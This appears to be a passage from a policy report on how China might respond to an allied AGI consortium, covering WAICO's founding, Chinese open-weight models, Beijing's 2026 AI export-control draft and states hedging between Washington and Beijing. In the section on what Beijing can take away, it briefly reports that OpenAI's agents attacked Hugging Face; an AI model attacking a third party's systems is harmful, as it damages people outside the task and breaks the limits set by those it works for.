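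The International Space Station was much more like an AGI consortium, because it was a joint project to build something technically difficult. China was not among its 16 member nations. Zaborsky suspected that American officials saw China's space programme as largely military and feared that sharing technology would strengthen it, though in public they said China's technology was immature. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with China without special approval. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022.

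Exclusion from the International Space Station may have had little to do with China's decision to build Tiangong, since China already planned a station in 2004, when it still hoped to join the international one. It built Tiangong as a national project, which corresponds to rung 2 of the response scale. China's planned research base on the Moon is a partial exception. China agreed to develop the base with Russia in 2021, months after the United States and seven partners signed their own accords on lunar exploration, and about a dozen more countries have joined the base project. This is the closest China has come to a joint project of the kind on rung 5.

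### When China joins and when it counters

Three conditions help explain these choices: whether China could join the club, whether the club was aimed at China, and whether China had the means to build a substitute.

| Case | Could China join? | Was China the target? | Could it build a substitute? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee, NSG | Yes | Partly, because of its exports | No need for one | Joined |
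| MTCR | No | Yes | No need for one | Kept similar rules, later complained at the UN |
| American missile defence | No | Beijing thought so | Not at the time | Gathered diplomatic support |
| World Bank, Asian Development Bank | Already a member, with few votes | No | Yes, it had the money | Stayed in and founded the AIIB |
| International Space Station | No | Partly, out of fear of helping its military | Yes, in time | Built its own |
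| American chip controls | No | Yes | Only slowly | Subsidised its chipmakers, copied the rules and retaliated |

China joined when the members wanted it in and it could have a real say. Otherwise, its response depended mostly on its means: it complained when it had little leverage, retaliated when it controlled something others needed, and built a substitute when it had the money and skill. Being the target seems to matter less, since China built an alternative to the World Bank even though the bank wasn't aimed at it. But six cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions reliably, especially when clubs aimed at China rarely offer it membership.

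Most proposals for a consortium fail the first two conditions because they exclude China and treat it as the adversary. China also has capable laboratories and plenty of money to build a substitute, though too few advanced chips. Its record therefore points to a national programme, retaliation through minerals and an open organisation such as WAICO, all at once. The lunar base shows that China might also recruit partners, but it has not yet made partners give up a rival institution in any of these cases.

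Forethought's consortium offers China membership, but on much worse terms than the NSG did. The NSG decides by consensus, so China gained the same veto as the United States and later used it to keep India out. China could also honour its existing contracts. In Forethought's project, the United States would have a majority and China would have to stop training its own frontier models. An offer closer to the NSG's would let China keep its existing models and block decisions it disliked, but the founders would find a Chinese veto very hard to accept.

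Even a generous offer might fail now. In 2004, Wolf described relations as at least as good as they had been at any time in 25 years, and President Bush's stated policy was to integrate China into global institutions. China wanted American reactors then, whereas today it exports its own. The NSG also asked China only to restrain its sales of a technology whose military benefits China already had, which is easier than giving up a weapon before anyone has built it. So we can learn the least about a consortium from the cases in which China joined. We can learn more from the rare-earth rules of 2025, because Xi was in charge and the dispute was partly about AI chips.

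China also took nine years to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group after Washington first asked, with a smaller step on the way and a commercial reward at the end. If AGI is only a few years off, a consortium could finish its work before a similar invitation had any effect.

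## The World AI Cooperation Organization: members, powers and capacity

If China formed a rival bloc, it would probably build on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which already has a founding treaty, a headquarters in Shanghai and 38 signatories. WAICO's stated purpose is to help countries develop, use and govern AI. To count as a bloc, it would need shared AI resources or binding duties, and there is little sign of either so far.

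### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, and Xi promoted it that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea. In June 2026 China was still preparing to set it up and inviting others to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

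China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the agreement, under which WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote both cooperation on AI and global governance of AI. The next day, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), a reporter asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's own work on governing AI. Lin said China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework, but he described no formal link between WAICO and the UN's work.

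SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, gives more detail. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, and it can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. WAICO has three priorities:

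- training, policy exchanges and joint research, so that developing countries can use AI;
- matching countries that want AI with those that can supply it, and building open-source software together;
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

The RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more technical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), including harmonising technical standards and ensuring that members' AI systems work together.

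Neither SESEC nor the ministry explains how the Council votes, who pays for WAICO, or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The voting rule matters most for whether WAICO could become a bloc. If the Council decides by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, any member could block a duty it disliked. If votes depend on financial contributions, as they largely do at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China would probably have a veto, but that would only let it stop decisions. To impose a duty on Brazil or Indonesia, China would need a majority and a rule that majority decisions bind everyone.

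China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries had become founding members, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. He also said that China would keep working to get the organisation running.

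Most of those 38 "members" may therefore have signed but not ratified. A country that signs a treaty subject to ratification must not undermine the treaty's purpose, but the terms don't bind it until it ratifies and the treaty takes effect. In early November, WAICO had many supporters but was still closer to a plan than a working institution.

### Who signed and who stayed away

SESEC lists the first 37 signatories:

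| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC includes Russia here) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
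| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Signing took little effort. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei and Togo sent ministers to Beijing, but Iran and Sudan signed through their ambassadors and Vietnam through the acting head of its embassy. Bangladesh decided to join only as an observer, according to BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026).

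No NATO country has joined, and neither have India, Japan, South Korea or Singapore. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy in WAICO. The absence of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates is a serious loss, since they have the money and energy to build large data centres. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Egypt and Nigeria are missing too. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the AI conference in Shanghai the day after the signing, but his country had not joined. North Korea, China's one treaty ally, is also absent, which suggests that members were not chosen for loyalty to Beijing.

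SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks high, since national figures add up to about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world. More than two-fifths of these people live in China.

WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN General Assembly, and are equal to about half the number of countries that voted for China's 2021 resolution on technology exports (78). They could give China a dependable core of votes against a consortium, but China would still need roughly 60 more for a majority of the whole Assembly. China also could not safely count on every signatory. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

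### What the members could contribute

SESEC notes that most members have limited technological abilities. China is the exception; its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The other members could contribute to a joint project, but mostly not what it would need most urgently.

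| What a large AI project needs | What China has | What the other members could add |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Huawei's chips, in short supply, and rented Nvidia chips | Chip packaging and testing in Malaysia, but no makers of advanced AI chips |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Weaker machines than the Dutch ones | None |
| Frontier laboratories | Several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | None at the frontier |
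| Electricity | About a third of the world's output | Oil, gas and hydropower, and uranium from Kazakhstan |
| Minerals | Most of the world's refining of rare earths and gallium | Nickel from Indonesia, platinum from South Africa |
| Users | 1.4 billion people | About 1.9 billion people |

The first three rows matter most in a race to AGI, and China's partners add almost nothing in them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked and China had 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Even if WAICO members had held all of that 10%, they and China together would have had only a third as much as the United States, and much of it was in Europe and Japan. The figures date from March 2025 and cover only a sample, and Chinese companies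 may have hidden some of their machines, but the gap is too wide for these problems to reverse the conclusion.

Partners may be most useful to Chinese laboratories as places to rent American chips, though Washington has restricted such rentals since November 2026. Malaysia has been one of the main locations for the data centres that offer them. Three WAICO members, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, are among the five countries that now need American licences to import advanced chips. A Chinese coalition that relied on these data centres would depend on Washington's permission.

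Suppose China instead supplied the chips itself, giving each of the other 37 signatories the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100s, about the size at which the new American rule begins to apply. That would take 27,750 chips, roughly enough for one fairly modest training cluster at a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory would lose the cluster, and none of the 37 countries would get enough computing power to train a leading model. They would benefit from being able to run existing models, but China can give away copies of its open-weight models without giving up any chips.

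The partners would be more useful to China if the contest were about spreading AI through the economy, because their energy, minerals and nearly two billion potential users would then matter much more. They could also help China retaliate against a consortium. China already restricts exports of gallium and rare earths on its own, and it could ask Indonesia to hold back nickel or Kazakhstan to hold back uranium. But both countries profit from selling these minerals, and Kazakhstan would have to act against a coalition it belongs to.

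### Training without conditions

The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places, which continue an older programme. A third Workshop on AI Capacity Building opened in Beijing in October 2025, nine months before WAICO existed, and China Daily (2025) reports that the foreign ministry presented it as a way to carry out a UN resolution.

Nothing in Xi's offer depends on joining WAICO. China will set up AI centres with six groupings, and in three of them most members haven't signed:

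| Grouping | Members | Of these, among WAICO's first 37 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 10 | 9 |
| BRICS (counting Saudi Arabia) | 11 | 7 |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations | 11 | 7 |
| African Union | 55 | 13 |
| Community of Latin American and Caribbean States | 33 | 5 |
| League of Arab States | 22 | 3 |

Egypt could use the African or Arab centre without signing anything. This open access makes China look generous, but it gives countries little reason to join the organization and leaves China little to threaten them with if they also buy American systems. A bloc usually keeps its benefits for members.

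Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* reports that WAICO's agreement is open to countries regardless of their political systems or values. Amodei's entente, by contrast, would have shared AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. China's approach makes recruiting easier, since countries as politically different as Brazil and Belarus can both sign, but it also gives the members less in common.

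The members' expectations are mostly economic. Pakistan wants to help bridge the global AI divide and make access fairer, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). An Iranian official proposed a regional AI academy, a free zone for AI businesses and a joint fund for start-ups and national projects at a UN meeting in Geneva in July.

China has not said publicly how much the package Xi announced will cost. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank began with $100 billion of authorised capital, which gave its members a concrete reason to take part. Chatham House's doubt about whether China will pay for the influence it wants therefore applies to WAICO as well. Members like Iran may lose interest if they hoped for investment and mostly get seminars.

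### Whether American policy caused it

People who see WAICO as proof that an American coalition provokes a Chinese one need the events to have happened in the right order. Mostly they did not:

| Period | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Global AI Governance Initiative, a day later |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, 23 July | Proposal for WAICO, 26 July |
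| November and December 2025 | Pax Silica, in December | Xi promotes WAICO, 1 November |
| June and July 2026 | Nine new parties and the European Union join Pax Silica, in June | 29 countries sign on 16 July, and eight more by 31 July |
| August to November 2026 | A draft letter tells countries to choose sides, in August; San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | China ratifies on 6 November; 38 signatories by 9 November |

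Pax Silica came too late to have caused the proposal, and the San Francisco Declaration could not have caused the ratification because it came nine days afterward. The AI Action Plan was published only three days before the proposal, so it can at most have prompted Beijing to announce something it had already prepared.

The idea goes back to October 2023, when China used its Initiative to call for discussions on a new international institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, KBC reported. As a guest at the ceremony, he had reason to be polite, but SESEC reaches much the same conclusion, describing WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules.

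This rules out some specific American causes, but not American policy in general. The Initiative came out a day after new chip controls and included a complaint about exclusive groups. Xu (2025), a Beijing commentator writing for state television shortly after Li's proposal, introduced WAICO as an answer to "deepening fractures across the global technology landscape". The American think tank NIPP goes further and reads it as a response to an American government intent on winning. Both readings are plausible but too broad to test, because China has complained about American technology policy for so long that almost anything it does will follow some American step.

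There is little sign that Pax Silica made Beijing hurry or recruit harder, though it could have. Li proposed WAICO at the Shanghai AI conference in 2025, and the members signed on the eve of the next one, so the conference's annual schedule explains the timing well enough. Recruitment doesn't follow American pressure closely either. WAICO gained 37 signatories in just over two weeks in July. After August, when Reuters reported the draft letter telling countries to choose, it gained only one more by 9 November. If American pressure were pushing countries toward China, we would expect recruitment to have sped up after the letter was reported. The pressure may instead have deterred some countries, or WAICO may have run out of countries that were ready to sign.

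In May 2025, 33 countries signed the founding convention of the International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese-sponsored body in Hong Kong that helps to settle disputes. Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia and Serbia were among them, and all five signed WAICO's agreement the following year. American AI policy gave no country a reason to join a mediation body, so China can evidently gather about 30 signatures for a new organisation whether or not the United States has founded a rival one. WAICO's membership is therefore very weak evidence of whether an allied consortium would provoke a Chinese-led bloc.

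### What it would take to become a bloc

WAICO sits on rung 3 of the response scale, as a governance organisation that also offers technical help. To reach rung 4 it would have to share AI resources on a serious scale and attach obligations to them. The Council's power to create subsidiary bodies might let it start a computing programme fairly quickly, but getting members to accept obligations would be harder. It could try four routes:

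| Route to rung 4 | What members would accept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power | Rules on who may use it and for what | Chinese laboratories need the chips |
| Preferential supply | A promise not to buy American AI | It would contradict China's talk of digital sovereignty |
| Binding technical standards | Chinese specifications for public purchases | Members that also want American or European systems |
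| Joint export controls | Limits on minerals for a consortium's members | The exporters would lose income |

Standards are the most likely route to a bloc, because they could work without anyone deciding to form one. If WAICO recommended a Chinese specification for government AI services, a member's ministries might write it into their tenders, mainly because it was available and came with free training. Chinese companies could then meet the requirements more cheaply than American ones, and the officials who attended the training would know how to use their products. After a few years, switching suppliers would mean replacing software and retraining staff. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will shape the standards or simply adopt China's. However, this process would make members more dependent on China than loyal to it, and they could still refuse to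 take sides on anything else.

The countries most willing to accept explicit obligations have the least to offer. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American sanctions, so they would give up little by promising not to buy American AI. But they couldn't supply the advanced chips that China lacks. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have larger markets or more useful industries, so they would lose much more by choosing a side. If Beijing wanted a real bloc, it would probably have an easier time forming a small one outside WAICO than persuading 37 other governments to change the terms they signed.

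Rung 5 would require China to share control of a frontier model with partners that contribute neither laboratories nor chips. Russia could contribute mathematicians and engineers, but China can hire them without giving the Russian government a vote.

A consortium could change this calculation by cutting off countries that haven't yet chosen a side. A country that can still buy Nvidia chips gives up a lot by signing an exclusive deal with China, while one that has already lost access to them gives up almost nothing. Forethought's proposed embargo would mostly avoid this problem, because it applies only to countries that keep training frontier models, and hardly any WAICO members apart from China do. The American licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil carries more of this risk, although it still allows sales. If a consortium turned such requirements into a lasting ban, China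 would gain the willing partners that WAICO has not been able to give it, though it would have to find chips for them.

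## Chinese open-weight models as an informal coalition

WAICO had 38 signatories in November 2026, but developers in many other countries already use Chinese AI. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Countries whose businesses and ministries came to rely on these models might align with China without signing an agreement. How closely they would align depends on how hard the models are to replace and what Beijing could take away.

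### How popular and how good the models are

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a leading website for sharing AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, found that Chinese models received 41% of the site's downloads between January and early December 2025, against 31% for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 1.4 billion downloads, compared with 544 million for Meta's models and 484 million for DeepSeek's. The count includes only downloads within a year of a model's release, which favours companies that release new models often.

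Downloads are a poor measure of dependence. They don't show where the users are or whether they did anything with the model, and one company's servers can fetch the same file many times. The totals also differ between sources. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites nearly one billion downloads of Qwen in all, well below Rhodium's figure for 2025 alone.

The best Chinese models are close to the American ones on many tests. When Goujon and colleagues published their report in August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 11th, DeepSeek V4 Pro 18th and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro 21st, all ahead of Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was 24th. Companies in both countries have since released newer models,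 so the order has probably changed.

Goujon and colleagues also use an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Since 2023 every model to set a new high on the index has been American, and Chinese models have followed 3 to 14 months later. That range covers both open and closed Chinese models, so the lag for open models alone could be longer.

### What ties users to a Chinese model

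Low prices are a large part of Chinese models' appeal. According to Goujon and colleagues, companies that use Chinese models for routine tasks and expensive American ones for difficult work can cut their running costs by up to 90%. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by making Chinese models the default for its engineers. This dependence is weak because Coinbase could change the default again if someone offered a better price. Chinese prices may also rise, since free weights earn their developers little, and some Chinese companies already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence.

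Adapting a model to local needs creates a somewhat stronger tie. A health ministry that trained Qwen further on its own records and in its national language would have to repeat the training and testing if it switched to another model. It would still have the records, though, which are probably the hardest part to collect.

Developers also get used to a model and build software around it. But Goujon and colleagues think companies will find it hard to lock users in, because changing models is far easier than changing hardware and many businesses already run several models at once.

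Chips could become the coalition's strongest tie. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Graylin and colleagues saw Chinese chipmakers advertising systems as tested or "ready" for the leading Chinese models. Zhipu had trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips. If future Chinese models ran best on Huawei hardware, a country that wanted to use the models would have a reason to buy the hardware, and data centres built with it would be expensive to replace.

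For now this tie is weak too, because Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind and in short supply. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips would barely hold them, with almost no memory left to run the model. A government that downloads Kimi K3 will therefore probably run it on Nvidia chips, owned or rented, and depend on Washington for access to them.

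The case that these models give China influence over standards is the most speculative. Goujon and colleagues argue that China will gain influence over AI norms and standards if other people build their software on Chinese models. Chatham House similarly thinks that China's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without popular models. Popular models do seem to help China get attention for that bid, but people can download Qwen without accepting any Chinese rule.

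### What Beijing and Washington can take away

Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so existing copies of Kimi K3 would keep working even if it banned all AI exports. Some users choose open weights for this reason. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which led to temporary shutdowns worldwide because nobody could instantly verify where users were. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safety rules blocked the requests, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

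Users who want a model that nobody can switch off are trying to avoid depending on any supplier, including a Chinese one. Open-weight users are therefore unlikely to join a bloc.

Beijing can still withhold later versions. A model from 2026 will run in 2028, but it will probably compare poorly with newer ones. The strength of this threat depends on the alternatives, and in August the best American open model on the Artificial Analysis list ranked 21 places below Kimi K3. China could also cut off cloud services immediately, or stop selling chips to a country that had built its data centres around them.

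Washington can also interrupt the supply. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and that one source thought the American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it into 2027. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, but a person familiar with its operations said the interval could grow to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

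Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the switch to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A consortium that controlled most advanced chips could therefore slow the flow of free Chinese models for a while without banning any of them.

### Business strategy or state strategy

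Chinese companies gave away models for their own reasons before the government made it national policy. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent released open models too. In a March 2025 Financial Times commentary, *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, Yoon explained that open release helped the companies get around American restrictions and let outside developers improve their models at little cost to the companies. The State Council promoted open models in its AI+ plan in August 2025, and Xi endorsed them again in July 2026.

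Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, and said Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Text-based AI services earn little inside China, so growth depends on foreign customers. Chinese executives might not tell foreign visitors about political pressure, but their commercial motives are a convincing explanation without it.

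Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, sees a deeper official commitment, which she traces to 2018, when American sanctions on ZTE persuaded Beijing to develop core technologies at home while keeping its links with innovators abroad. Both accounts can be true, since the companies began for commercial reasons and Beijing found that their free models suited its diplomacy.

The interests of Beijing and the companies can still diverge. Graylin and colleagues report that companies planning to expand abroad often resist government requests for shares because state ownership can be a liability there. To use open models as the basis for a bloc, Beijing would need to decide who gets them. Until 2026 it mostly left that decision to the companies.

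### The export controls of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to their models. The proposals covered both open-weight and closed models, and possibly unreleased ones. In mid-August Beijing was still weighing restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

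The ministry published a draft on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. It would control the weights and core know-how of any large model that passes one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or efficiency.

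According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have passed the first test, since the largest training runs used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Four models, including Kimi K3, pass the second. The draft doesn't specify which rankings count for the third. It will probably cover more models soon, because Alibaba plans to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports.

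For the models it covers, the draft treats each route abroad differently, as the commerce ministry's statement of the same day explains:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or other online service | Not an export |
| By using weights or research that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading newly released open weights | Automatic licence |
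| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| By installing a restricted model on their own servers under contract | An export that needs a licence |

The draft would keep open release easy, but companies would need a licence for something they used to do freely. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the outflow continue while making clear that it can stop it. Companies had to begin registering such exports at once. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

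The final rules may be stricter or looser than the draft. On 20 November, five days after the comment period ended, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described their scope as unsettled. A source quoted in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* expected Beijing to adopt them by the end of the year.

Some companies are already more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Alibaba, whose open models are the most downloaded, may also have had commercial reasons for withholding the weights.

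In its statement, the ministry also promises that China will give "more convenience and support" to technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. This goes further than the training and AI centres Xi offered in July, which countries could use without joining. It brings China a little closer to rung 4 of the response scale, though members promise nothing in return.

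The promise of preferential access has little value while China gives its best models to everyone. If China stopped doing so, that access could become a strong reason to join WAICO, and Beijing could attach conditions to it. A telling sign of this change would be a leading model that only WAICO members could install on their own servers.

American policy probably influenced the draft. Outlook India reports that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, and Washington had just restricted foreigners' access to it. The draft's threshold of 10^26 calculations first appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden. As with its 2025 rare-earth rules, China copied an American method and acted alone. The commerce ministry says the draft isn't aimed at any country.

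### Whether the users form a counter-bloc

The people who use Chinese models are not a counter-bloc. They have made no promises to China, and they can use American models as well. Many are in countries aligned with the United States. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba even though India signed the San Francisco Declaration. Amazon's cloud service offers Zhipu's models to its customers. Coinbase and Hugging Face have downloaded Chinese weights, but that does not make them members of a Chinese bloc.

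Free models could still weaken an allied consortium by making membership less valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values access to the consortium's best model at 100 and a free Chinese model at 80, and that joining would cost it 30 in lost business with China. Without the free model, the country gains 70 by joining. With the free model available, joining gives the country only 20 more in AI value, less than the 30 it would lose, so the country stays out. To attract the country, the consortium would have to offer something else, such as chips, money or a vote.

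This effect depends on the free models staying close to the consortium's in capability. If the consortium built AGI worth 300 to the same country while the free model was still worth 80, the country would gain 190 by joining, even after losing its business with China. Free models therefore weaken a consortium most in the years before it builds AGI. They also don't give anyone a say in how the consortium uses AGI, or protect anyone against it. Beijing would fear a decisive American advantage just as much no matter how many people used Qwen.

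Free models also make it harder for China to form a bloc, since a country that can download Kimi K3 has little reason to accept obligations in exchange for it. If a consortium were founded, Beijing would have to choose between giving its models to everyone, which would undercut the consortium's offer, and reserving them for countries that took its side. While China is behind, giving them to everyone is easier and probably more effective. Reserving them would become more attractive if Chinese models took the lead, or if Beijing decided they were too dangerous to give away.

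## States that deal with both the United States and China

Reserving its best models for friendly countries would gain Beijing a bloc only if enough governments were willing to give up American technology in return. Most governments that have spoken publicly about this choice want technology from both countries. International relations scholars call this hedging, which means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either.

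### How hedging works with AI

Much of the research on hedging is about how Southeast Asia has dealt with China's rise. In 2005 the political scientist Evelyn Goh described hedging as what states do when they cannot settle on a simpler course, such as opposing a great power, siding with it or staying neutral. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who compared Malaysia and Singapore in 2008, stressed that a hedging state pursues two opposite aims. It tries to benefit from good relations with a power while protecting itself in case those relations go bad.

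AI suits this strategy fairly well because a country can buy different layers of the AI stack (chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications) from different suppliers. But the layers also give suppliers more places to attach conditions, and some layers are much more sensitive than others.

| Layer | Dealing with both sides |
|---|---|
| Minerals and energy | Fairly easy, since the buyer hands over few secrets |
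| Chips and data centres | Hard, since Washington licenses the best chips and fears that Chinese companies will use them |
| Models | Easy so far, since a business can run Chinese and American models side by side |
| Technical standards | Easy while the two sides' standards are compatible, expensive if they diverge |

American officials make a similar distinction. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, about countries close to China, such as Kazakhstan. He separated minerals from chipmaking and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

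### The "pick sides" letter

By August Washington was considering a stricter rule. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an "AI Opportunity Statement", a symbolic June declaration of common purpose with the United States. The signatories included the members of Pax Silica and other countries that wanted to work with Washington on AI. AsiaOne reports that officials wrote in the draft that nobody could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", though the draft didn't name China or WAICO.

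Washington may never have sent the letter. The draft was undated, ChinaTechNews described it as still unsent on 19 August, and no known later report confirms that it was sent. But the State Department has since taken much the same position in public. According to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn between them*, the department said that a country "substantively engaging" with groups that promote a rival approach to AI could not also count as a trusted member of Pax Silica.

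The public version's phrase "substantively engaging" is slightly softer than the draft, which ruled out membership of a conflicting initiative. The new wording would let Washington overlook a country that signed WAICO's agreement and then did little. Washington also hasn't written the rule into anything its partners have signed. The San Francisco Declaration, which came three months after the leak, refers to "aligned partners", but the text in Tulsa Today contains no clause against joining other organisations.

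### When it pays to keep both

A simple calculation shows how much pressure it would take to make a hedging state choose. Suppose American access is worth 10 to the state and Chinese access is worth 6 (both numbers are invented). Keeping both is worth 16 if Washington does nothing and 6 if Washington cuts the state off. If the chance of a cut-off is q, keeping both is worth 16 − 10q on average. Choosing the United States alone is worth 10, so the state does better by keeping both as long as q is below 0.6.

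The threshold is the value of what the state would give up on the Chinese side, divided by the value of what Washington could take away. Changing either number gives very different results:

| Situation | Given up by dropping China | Lost if Washington retaliates | Keep both if the chance of retaliation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 10 | Below 60% |
| Washington would withhold only half of its technology | 6 | 5 | Anything, even 100% |
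| American threats make a second supplier more valuable | 8 | 10 | Below 80% |
| Washington asks the state only to leave WAICO | 1 | 10 | Below 10% |
| A consortium's AI makes American access worth 30 | 6 | 30 | Below 20% |

The third row describes how pressure can backfire. A state hedges partly for insurance, and it has more reason to hedge once its main supplier has threatened to cut it off. The fourth row may be the most realistic, because Washington's draft was about memberships. Countries can download Chinese models and use the AI centres that Xi promised without belonging to WAICO, so they would lose little by leaving unless Beijing took offence. Washington could therefore get its way on membership and find that its partners used as much Chinese AI as before.

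### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026 and attended the founding of WAICO in Shanghai three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also went to Shanghai, where he sat beside Xi at the opening of the AI conference and began his speech in Mandarin, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

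The country has worked this way for decades, under what it calls a "multi-vector" foreign policy. Kukeyeva's *From Balancing to Active Hedging* argues that the country became more active after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It now tries to reduce its exposure to any one power and to use its seats in international forums for economic and political gain.

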